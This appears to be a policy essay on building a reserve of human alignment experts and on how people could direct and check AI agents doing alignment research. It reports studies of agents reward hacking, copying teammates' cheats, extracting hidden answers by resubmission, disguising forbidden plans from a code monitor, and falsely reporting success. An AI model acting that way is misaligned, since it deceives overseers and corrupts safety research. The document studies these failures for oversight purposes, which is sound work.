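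By 2024 Sentinel had nine reservists. It was looking for what Sentinel's *Emergency response team* calls "capable strays", independent people who may not have a conventional job. Someone at a large company such as Google probably has more money and prestige but less freedom to leave at once. Recruiting such independent people is a sensible way to build a reserve quickly, but it would suit alignment less well, since many of the experts an alignment reserve would want have jobs at large companies.

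The team had a partial trial when Iran attacked Israel. Sentinel's forecasters warned of the attack a week before and again the day before, and some of the reservists met during and after it. They learned how to assemble faster next time but took no action. Sempere wrote afterwards on Manifund that he felt much better about Sentinel's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than its ability to do anything about it. He had faced the same problem in 2022, when he and a colleague foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. They made about $19,000 on prediction markets but could not help enough people get out.

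An alignment reserve could have the same trouble. Its members might assemble within two days and then find that they had no access to the model they wanted to study, no computing power and nobody at the company willing to act on their results. The organisers would have to negotiate all of this before activation, along with leave from the reservists' employers.

In *Sentinel* (2025), rai and Sempere still liked the idea of people agreeing in advance to help in an emergency, but now saw their own way of organising it as "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable". They had been choosing reservists themselves, which made them a bottleneck. They now wanted an alert system that anyone could join by listing their skills, so that Sentinel could quickly reach the most suitable volunteers in a crisis by text, phone or other means. Their budget is a rare indication of what a reserve might cost.

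| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Alert system, including development and the first 12 months | $130,000 |
| Head of emergency response, for one year | $150,000 |
| Emergency fund that staff could spend within 24 hours | $100,000 |
| Three drills | $45,000 |
| Total | $425,000 |

This is about a sixth of the $2.5 million grant that Hobbhahn proposed for a small research organisation. Still, Sentinel had not funded any of this smaller sum by November 2025. It had raised about $700,000 towards a total budget of $1.6 million, and the money went to forecasting, software and other work. Its founders gave emergency response less attention that year because they were short of funds. The price is also low because volunteers who fill in a form have not made the promise that ALERT wanted from its reservists.

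### What a government reserve would need

A government could pay for a reserve much more easily than a small charity could, but it would face other obstacles. The Institute for Law & AI examined them in its 2025 study of surge capacity, written with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA. The study covers national security crises, such as an attack that uses AI to disable critical infrastructure, rather than alignment research, but many of the practical problems would be similar.

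The study argues for a reserve partly on grounds of cost. The government could not afford to employ hundreds of specialists permanently at private-sector salaries, and legal limits on pay would probably rule it out anyway. AI also changes so fast that the people who work on the newest systems, mostly outside government, usually have the most current knowledge. Reservists who keep those jobs stay up to date, in effect at their employers' expense. An alignment reserve would get less of this benefit from recruits in other fields, because their ordinary work wouldn't keep their knowledge of alignment current.

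The proposed National AI Reserve Corps would have its own office, which would recruit the experts, get them security clearances and run joint exercises, perhaps twice a year. These could take place alongside major AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway. When called up, members would become "special government employees", who can work for the government for up to 130 days a year while collecting a salary from their usual employer. They would also have job protection similar to that of military reservists.

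Most of the benefit would come from doing the paperwork early. Even the government's faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely guarded intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000, so 50 of them would cost more than $250,000. Temporary clearances can save several months, though some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are little use. If crunch time lasted only six months, as in Cotra's shortest scenario, a government that began recruiting on the first day might get its first experts only halfway through.

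Some experts could not join because only US citizens can hold a clearance, and immigrants make up a large share of the country's best AI researchers. Past drug use disqualifies some candidates at certain agencies and discourages others from applying. Several researchers at leading AI companies told the study's interviewers that they would be less likely to work for a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security, because of its bureaucracy and the work it does.

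Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Technology companies often pay their staff partly in shares, and federal criminal law forbids government employees, even temporary ones, from working on a matter that would directly affect their own finances. Few people would sell their shares for a few weeks' service. Agencies can grant waivers or keep certain information from certain people, but they need to arrange this before a crisis. Many of these rules would not apply to a private alignment reserve, but it would still face the underlying problem. If a company's model appeared to be deceiving its users, some of the people best qualified to investigate would own shares in that company or a rival.

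Employers might want to help, perhaps to improve their relations with the government, but they would worry about their trade secrets and might refuse to release their experts just when a crisis made those experts most valuable. The Institute for Law & AI suggests public recognition, tax incentives and modest financial support for employers that take part, but it still regards weak incentives as a central challenge for any reserve.

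Retainer contracts might avoid some of these difficulties. Under what the study calls a "zero-hour" arrangement, an expert gets a clearance and a building pass in advance, continues in an ordinary job and bills the government only for hours worked. Agencies can also sign general agreements with several companies and order specific services later. These agreements take months to set up, but an agency can then complete an order within weeks, or two months at most. The US disaster agency, FEMA, already buys goods and services this way. Contractors' employees are generally exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules for government staff. However, an agency must have enough experts of its own to direct the contractors and judge their work, so it still needs capable research managers.

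The US government has since adopted part of the idea. In June 2026, President Trump gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set no date for finishing. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik points out that the reserve has no dedicated funding and no basis in law to protect it from a change of administration. She wants Congress to establish and fund a similar pool, whose members would already have clearances.

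### An alignment reserve would have to start from scratch

No standing reserve of alignment researchers seems to exist, though a company or an informal network might keep a private list that would be hard to detect from outside. ALERT and Sentinel were both meant for catastrophes of every kind, the planned American reserve is for national security, and programmes that bring experienced people into AI safety prepare them for full-time jobs. A funder who wanted an alignment reserve would have to create one, and ALERT's history suggests finding the director first.

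The funder could not copy an existing design, because crunch time would probably last much longer than the emergencies these reserves are for. The Institute for Law & AI envisioned call-ups lasting days or weeks. Cotra's minimum for crunch time is six months, and Hobbhahn's range extends to three years. An employer who would release someone for two weeks may not do so for a year. Even a special government employee, who can serve 130 days in a year, would reach that limit before Cotra's shortest scenario ended.

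A reserve costs little to maintain, but pay would become a much larger expense once the reservists were called up. At the $150,000 a year that Sentinel budgeted for its head of emergency response, 40 reservists would cost $6 million for one year of full-time work, and experienced machine learning researchers would probably expect more. The funder would have to set that money aside or get a firm commitment from someone else, because raising it during crunch time might take too long.

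It is also unclear what the reservists would do. In 2022 Charles He, commenting on the ALERT proposal, asked what an emergency organisation for AI would look like, and later concluded that nobody had a good idea. Alignment reservists would do research, at least in part, but few people have tested how quickly an expert from another field can become useful at it.

A funder could run a small trial, rather than recruit 50 people, to find out whether outside experts could contribute within days or would need months of training first. Another commenter had advised ALERT to start small so that it could correct its early mistakes before they became habits. For an alignment reserve, this might mean one research manager and five or six outside experts, some of whom already know each other, spending two weeks on a real alignment problem. Sentinel budgeted $15,000 for each of its drills, and this trial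 would be cheap even if it cost several times as much.

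## The case for recruiting people to direct and check automated research

A funder could also combine the two options. AI agents would do most of the research, and the people recruited beforehand would choose the problems, design the evaluations and judge the results. This would settle what alignment reservists would do once they arrived, which the existing plans for reserves leave open.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorted alignment research by how soon AI was likely to take it over. AI was already automating well-specified technical work, such as running a known set of tests on a new model, and he expected it to do nearly all of this work within 6 to 12 months. He expected more open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for sycophancy, to take longer. He thought people would remain essential longest for formalisation and strategic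 judgement. Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to study. For example, researchers need to define deception exactly enough to be confident that a test measures it. Strategic judgement means deciding which threats matter and which lines of research deserve support.

Africa therefore wants funders to stop paying people to carry out experiments and to invest in senior researchers who are good at deciding what to study. In March 2026 he guessed that AI might roughly double the speed of formalisation over the next 18 months by suggesting many versions of a question, but that people would still be needed to assess them. He admitted that the quantitative evidence was thin, and he had low confidence in his advice to hire many such researchers.

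Once people have chosen the problem and the benchmarks, agents may not need their ideas. In Anthropic's experiment on known alignment failures, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

### How research can mislead when no AI is sabotaging it

The case for checking the agents' work rests largely on an argument from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that the research will look convincing and that the developer will deploy a misaligned model in the belief that it is safe. They assume that no AI is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, because the developer would at least know about that failure.

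They imagine AI development as a series of generations, in which agents of one generation work with people to study the next. This automated alignment research is supposed to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. The estimate also has to be accurate. Of a hundred models each judged 99% likely to be safe, about 99 should be safe.

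The next premise is that producing such an estimate requires doing hard-to-supervise tasks. A task is hard to supervise when it lacks clear criteria and people's judgement about it is also unreliable. People can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is difficult to define what makes it show one. But nineteenth-century physicists judged poorly when they widely accepted, without evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

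Alignment researchers face this difficulty when they interpret their measurements. Nobody can safely put a very powerful AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models or signals from inside a model. They must judge how much the results reveal about the model they care about, and combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be linked. Even routine work involves such judgements. For example, an agent trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what happens.

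Research will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people or agents do it, because agents trained on flawed human judgement learn its flaws. Current models already make many mistakes in complex research, and some cheat when they can't succeed honestly. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so these figures are a poor guide to how many subtler ones go unnoticed.

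Bowkis and colleagues then give five reasons why errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research:

1. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.
2. Agents make mistakes that people rarely make. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
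3. Copies of an agent share weights, data and training methods, so their errors are more alike than those of separate human researchers.
4. Agents can produce a great deal of research, which creates more hidden links between results and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
5. A solution for superhuman AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The fifth reason is also a reason to doubt human review, since more reviewers would not help if none could follow the argument. The other four leave more for people to do, especially keeping control of the measures of success. If agents devise their own measures, a flaw in one will affect all the research that relies on it.

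The last premise is that an error in alignment research might be discovered only after the developer has deployed a misaligned model. In most fields, an error that reviewers miss is discovered when somebody builds on the result and it fails. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, says in an interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours that developers notice when a capabilities experiment produces a weak model and try again, but that a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

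Bowkis and colleagues accept that developers get safe feedback from models too weak to cause a catastrophe, but they fear that methods which work on these models will fail on superhuman ones. They conclude that agents must do the hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time, and that human approval alone cannot train them to do so. Their argument shows that a developer could be badly misled, but they do not estimate how likely this is.

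### Ten studies with one shared flaw

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each present evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is false, all ten may be wrong.

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any research, that the model is scheming. Each study is a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The model passes all ten. If q is the probability that a scheming model would pass all ten, then by Bayes' rule:

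chance of scheming = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8)

If the tests are independent, q is one half to the tenth power, or 1/1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model passes every test, then q is slightly more than 0.1. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40, about a hundred times higher.

| Evidence | Chance of scheming |
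|---|---|
| No studies | 20% |
| Ten independent studies | 0.02% |
| Ten studies sharing a theory with a 10% chance of being false | 2.5% |
| Twenty studies sharing that theory | 2.4% |
| Ten studies sharing a theory with a 1% chance of being false | 0.3% |

Ten more studies based on the same theory barely change the chance of scheming. If reviewers instead test the theory and reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming falls about ninefold. An hour spent looking for assumptions the studies share could therefore be far more useful than an hour spent checking another study.

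The combined estimate can be too low even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake. Each could allow for the risk of a false theory by reporting that a scheming model would pass 55% of the time instead of 50%. Someone who multiplied the ten figures would still put the chance of scheming at only 0.06%.

Two papers that use the same technique obviously share its weaknesses, but a group of papers can depend on each other in ways that nobody would notice by comparing them in pairs. A developer could avoid part of the problem by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, though it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

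### Which research people most need to check

Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can test by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Conceptual research includes identifying threats that nobody can test for yet and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Carlsmith believes people have a fairly good record of judging ordinary science, where they can test predictions, and a weaker one in philosophy, futurism and politics, where disagreements tend to last.

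The distinction depends on what people can test before they have to rely on the work. Carlsmith does not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research in his sense, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could check its predictions.

He proposes automating the empirical research first, then using a great deal of it to help automate the conceptual research. People can evaluate work by examining either the work itself or the process that produced it. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can check the physics or find out who wrote it and how. Automated researchers could improve both kinds of evaluation. They could test many ways for people and AI to assess difficult work together, study when good performance on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, and search models' internals for signs of deception.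 People might then have good reason to trust an AI's conceptual work even where they could not fully judge it.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. But he accepts that a safety case for such an AI would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to judge the risk from the combined experimental evidence. Bowkis and colleagues think the difficulty starts earlier, with deciding what each experiment implies about alignment. A funder can concentrate human reviewers on safety cases and threat models if Carlsmith is right, but would also need them to check individual experiments if Bowkis and colleagues are right.

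A commenter on the essay doubted that any amount of work could make alignment research as easy to automate as capabilities research, which companies can ultimately judge by measures such as revenue.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Even research with clear tests needs supervision, because agents that work together can copy each other's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models, though about four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

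Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some cheated by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

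Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Then 172 other agents each saw one of these cheats in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of the agents cheated anyway.

Early warnings worked much better than late ones. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on the cheat yet, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted. A second warning also helped. In teams with one cheater and no verdicts in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

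Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three more rounds, the share of cheaters reached 30% where the planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings.

The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. However, Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates in alignment research could be very different.

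Still, a pipeline could easily have the same weakness. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the agents shared their results and code on a forum with a leaderboard. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Software can enforce the first rule. A person who reads agents' complaints about faulty tests and fixes them within hours would help with the second. A reservist who arrived weeks later could identify which results depended on a cheat but could not stop it from spreading.

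Anyone who read the code in these experiments could recognise the cheating. The subtler errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues might spread in the same way, but Vaid did not test this.

### Would a human reserve find the errors?

These arguments support having good reviewers, but a reserve might not supply them. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make undetected errors on the same tasks as AI does. They think a developer could improve human judgement by choosing and training reviewers carefully, giving them better software and structuring their discussions, but that these measures would probably not be enough.

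Experts disagree about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, to score 135 research proposals written by AI. When two researchers compared the same proposals, they agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, researchers from outside the pair agreed 68% of the time. But such cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons, and across all comparisons agreement after discussion was 49%.

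The result suggests that a few extra reviewers could not reliably tell a developer which line of research to pursue, although agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right, and finished research may be easier to judge than proposals. People still matched a researcher's preferences more often than AI did. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one proposal. Other researchers shared that preference an estimated 77% of the time, while Fable 5, the best of the AI models tested, chose the same proposal 60% of the time.

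Recordings of the discussions suggest where more reviewers would help. In 17% of the disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, which another reader can often correct. Another 23% arose because the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings. In those cases, another reader may only add a third opinion.

Extra reviewers are least useful when they share the same bias. Suppose each of five reviewers finds half the flaws in a piece of research. If chance determines which flaws each one misses, all five will miss only about 3%. But if 40% of the flaws lie in assumptions that everyone in the field accepts, reviewers from that field will miss at least 40%, however many the funder adds. Recruiting from several fields should reduce the overlap in what reviewers miss, since a statistician or a security specialist may question something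 that alignment researchers take for granted. These specialists would miss other errors because they know less about alignment.

Reservists would also review this work only occasionally. Someone who reads agents' research every day learns which mistakes each model tends to make, and has to learn again when a new model arrives. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse an occasional reviewer would be. In the study by Baig and colleagues, 9% of disagreements arose because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and a reservist who had spent the past year on something else would presumably miss such work more often. But occasional reviewers might notice problems that the regular staff had stopped seeing.

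A few people should probably do the daily checking full-time. Reservists would be better suited to work that can wait a few days and benefits from independence, such as auditing a safety case before the developer relies on it.

### Training agents and helping reviewers

Developers might reduce the need for human reviewers by training agents to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well. One approach is to train them on similar tasks with known answers and rely on generalisation. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design good new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn about the tests rather than honesty. The developer also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless someone can judge the harder task.

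Irving distrusts this kind of generalisation, partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind model. He told Reed that Sparrow had learned fairly well not to be racist when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write horribly racist poems.

The other approach is scalable oversight, which often means dividing a difficult judgement into parts that people can judge more easily. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person may need to check only the point that decides the dispute. Irving uses an example from politics to show why a capable opponent helps. As majority leader of the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson would wait until enough of his opponents had left the chamber and then call the vote. Irving suggests that if an equally skilled rival had explained the trick to everyone, even people who could not have discovered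 it themselves would have seen that it was unfair and changed the rule.

Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with using this approach for safety assessments. Some parts will still require judgements on which experts disagree, and there is no good method yet for recombining answers whose errors are linked, as they are in the ten studies.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He thinks people need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They could read and understand its work because it would be in their own field. Researchers have already made progress measurable in several areas, for instance by having one AI audit another's behaviour. If agents have poor judgement about which ideas are promising, they can try many, filter the results and replicate the most interesting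 ones. Leike adds that researchers spend only a small fraction of their time on such judgements, so automating everything else would still help enormously. But he acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025.

Replication would expose accidental errors but not a false assumption that every replication shared. A commenter on Leike's post added that every stage of research involves judgement. An agent writing the code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices, including which results to plot and which patterns to point out, and people can't realistically check them all.

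AI could also make human review more efficient. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that preserve as much of the information as possible. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, to show how much those studies left out. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer linked results to combine.

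Researchers would need expert judgements to develop and test many of these methods. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) assembles three benchmarks for reasoning that experiments can't readily check. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing methods of AI assistance on problems that only specialists can judge. The specialists' answers would show whether a method had helped other people judge correctly.

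Carlsmith warns that a shortage of good examples and expert feedback could prevent automation. A funder could ask recruits to start supplying both well before crunch time. For instance, the ten researchers who worked with Baig and colleagues created a test that developers can now use on each new model. Part-time experts could do this kind of work before the reserve is activated, and the results would remain useful even if those experts were unavailable later.

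### The skills to recruit for

Few people have all the skills needed to direct and check automated research, so a reserve would have to include people from several backgrounds.

| Skill | What the person would do | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Formalising problems | Turn a vague worry into a precise question and a way to measure it | Senior alignment researchers, theoretical scientists |
| Choosing directions | Decide which projects the agents should start or drop | Experienced research leaders |
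| Designing evaluations | Build held-out tests and look for ways to cheat on them | Machine learning and security |
| Combining evidence | Find assumptions that studies share and estimate the overall risk | Statistics, forecasting, safety engineering |
| Judging arguments | Examine threat models and safety cases that nobody can test | Philosophy, alignment theory |
| Checking theory | Decide whether a theorem describes the real problem | Mathematics, theoretical computer science |
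| Supervising agents | Read logs, correct faulty tests and pass on warnings quickly | Engineering, research management |

Formalising problems and choosing directions require the most knowledge of alignment, so the few senior alignment researchers will probably have to do most of both. Outsiders could start helping to combine evidence sooner. Safety engineers, for example, have proposed using Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Forecasters also have to combine judgements that share sources of error. Africa suggests considering people who have management experience, or who have thought hard about how to organise groups, to supervise agents.

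Resolution, which Irving co-founded, is planning something similar with permanent staff. According to Reed's interview, it will combine excellent mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with substantial AI automation. Irving thinks theoretical work is unusually well suited to this because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs. If this works, funders will have a better idea of which outside experts become useful quickly.

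A funder could test candidates with an exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose for studying review methods. An agent hides errors in a collection of research papers, and people with AI assistance try to find them. At least one error should be an assumption that several papers share, since a reviewer who checks each paper separately will miss it. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, but the exercise would still identify people who miss the easy ones. Candidates should also state how confident they are in each answer, because reviewers who can tell when their judgement is unreliable will know when to ask for a second opinion.

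## How much alignment research AI can already do

A funder needs these recruits only for work that AI cannot do without them. Two experiments by Anthropic and its fellowship programme give the most direct evidence of what that work is. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave AI agents an open research problem. In August, Chen and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which agents worked on ten known failings of language models. The agents got better results than human researchers in both experiments, but each experiment had an agreed way to score results. AI still does much worse on research without one.

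### Learning from a weak teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Wen and colleagues studied this problem with a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the advanced AI. The small model, called the weak teacher, had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the strong model had four billion. In the main task, the teacher compared pairs of replies to a user and labelled the one it predicted people would prefer. Its labels were often wrong, and a strong model trained to copy them would copy the mistakes too, so the aim was to find a training method that let the strong model outperform its teacher.

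The team measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the preferred reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

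Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. In the example above, the researchers' result would raise the strong model's accuracy from 60% to about 65%, and the agents' result would raise it to just over 79%.

The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour. Two human researchers working eight hours a day for seven days would have cost roughly the same, $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid theirs. But the agents worked about seven times as many hours. They could also invent new methods, while the human researchers only tuned existing ones.

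Some of the inventions were simple and others were odd. One rated each training example by how well the teacher's label fitted the way the strong model already represented the data, for instance by checking whether similar examples had the same label. It then trained the strong model on the better half of the examples and reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues called this idea alien but could still understand it. Checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have.

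The figure of 0.97 may overstate how well the best method would do on new data. The agents could send as many predictions as they liked to the server that held the answers, so in effect they were developing their methods against the test. The team therefore tried two of the leading methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, the best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, the latter about twice the score of the best method tuned by people. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse at judging code. This method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

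The agents also cheated in ways that nobody on the team had predicted. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted answers from the server by changing one prediction and resubmitting the whole set. If the score went up, the new answer was correct. They used this trick only on the five examples they were least sure about.

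The team detected and disqualified these entries, but when it blocked one trick, the agents found another. Limiting submissions worked only when the agents were allowed no more than about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, they planned their submissions more carefully and still cheated. Maths and coding offered so many shortcuts that the team had the agents develop their methods only on the chat task.

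Developers need methods that work on commercial models, and the one that Wen and colleagues tried did not. They adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, and the model improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The method depends on the strong model having fairly clear preferences before training, and the team could extract only faint ones from Sonnet 4, perhaps because it asked for them too crudely. Anthropic's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78. The team tried no other method on Sonnet 4, so the result is little evidence about the one that reached 0.97.

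### Ten known failures

Chen and colleagues gave their agents the more practical job of improving a small open model, with about two to seven billion parameters, on each of ten failures. The failures were sycophancy, deception, power seeking, reward hacking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards) and obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes.

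In the harness, meaning the scaffold together with its rules and scoring system, four agents first read the published research on a failure and wrote a shared survey. Five others, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the latest results, searched the web, ranked a few methods and wrote up the top one. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training examples from a stronger model. Another check compared the code with the written description. The agent could train the model and send it for scoring only after both checks. Every round began with a blank session, so the agents kept a file of notes on what they had already tried.

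For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The trained models, and larger models trained in the same way, also did better in almost all the open-ended conversations that the team ran with an auditing tool called Petri. The Petri results are better evidence, because the team had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to audit. But when agents worked against only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. A funder who wants agents to fix a failure will therefore probably need several benchmarks for it.

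For comparison, the team recruited 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

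The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents could revise a method after seeing its score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The scoring rule probably made this worse, since a method gets zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. With one test run, a researcher might have noticed the problem and fixed it. Researchers at the leading companies might also have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives.

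The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good, but random variation in training and scoring typically moved each score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The human ideas, at about four per failure, had far fewer chances to benefit from luck. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits show that the agents made real improvements, but not how large their lead over the researchers would be in a fair contest.

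The costs are easier to compare. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher would earn in eight hours. Training 150 models at half an hour each also took about 75 hours on a high-end chip. Still, once the benchmarks and harness exist, the agents' labour is a small expense.

After the runs, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious case in full and confirmed cheating in 39 methods (2.4%), which the team excluded. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In 10, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved its code. Some cases involved more than one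 kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

These agents had fewer opportunities to cheat than those in the April experiment, since they never handled the test questions and a monitor read their code before it ran. The 2.4% figure includes only cheating that AI reviewers could recognise. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

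They also made an early attempt to improve a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to reduce all ten failures at once. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

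This result is more encouraging than the attempt with Sonnet 4, since a weaker model did useful work on a stronger one. However, the unfinished version had already been trained on some alignment data, so the agent's work does not account for the whole 65%. Sonnet 5 also used Petri to choose between its datasets, and the score covers only the ten failures.

### Whether the agents needed human direction

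The two teams seem to disagree about whether agents benefit from human direction. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that were each given a different starting direction with nine that were given none. The directions were deliberately vague, so one agent was told only that it might use tools for examining a model's internals, and another that it might give some training examples more weight than others. The agents with directions improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. Those without soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model learn from its own predictions, but still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

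In the August experiment, agents started from a researcher's written idea in 30 runs and chose their own ideas in another 30. Agents given a human idea had to implement it first, but could abandon it after a fair try if something else worked better. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five different human ideas to five agents working together did not help either.

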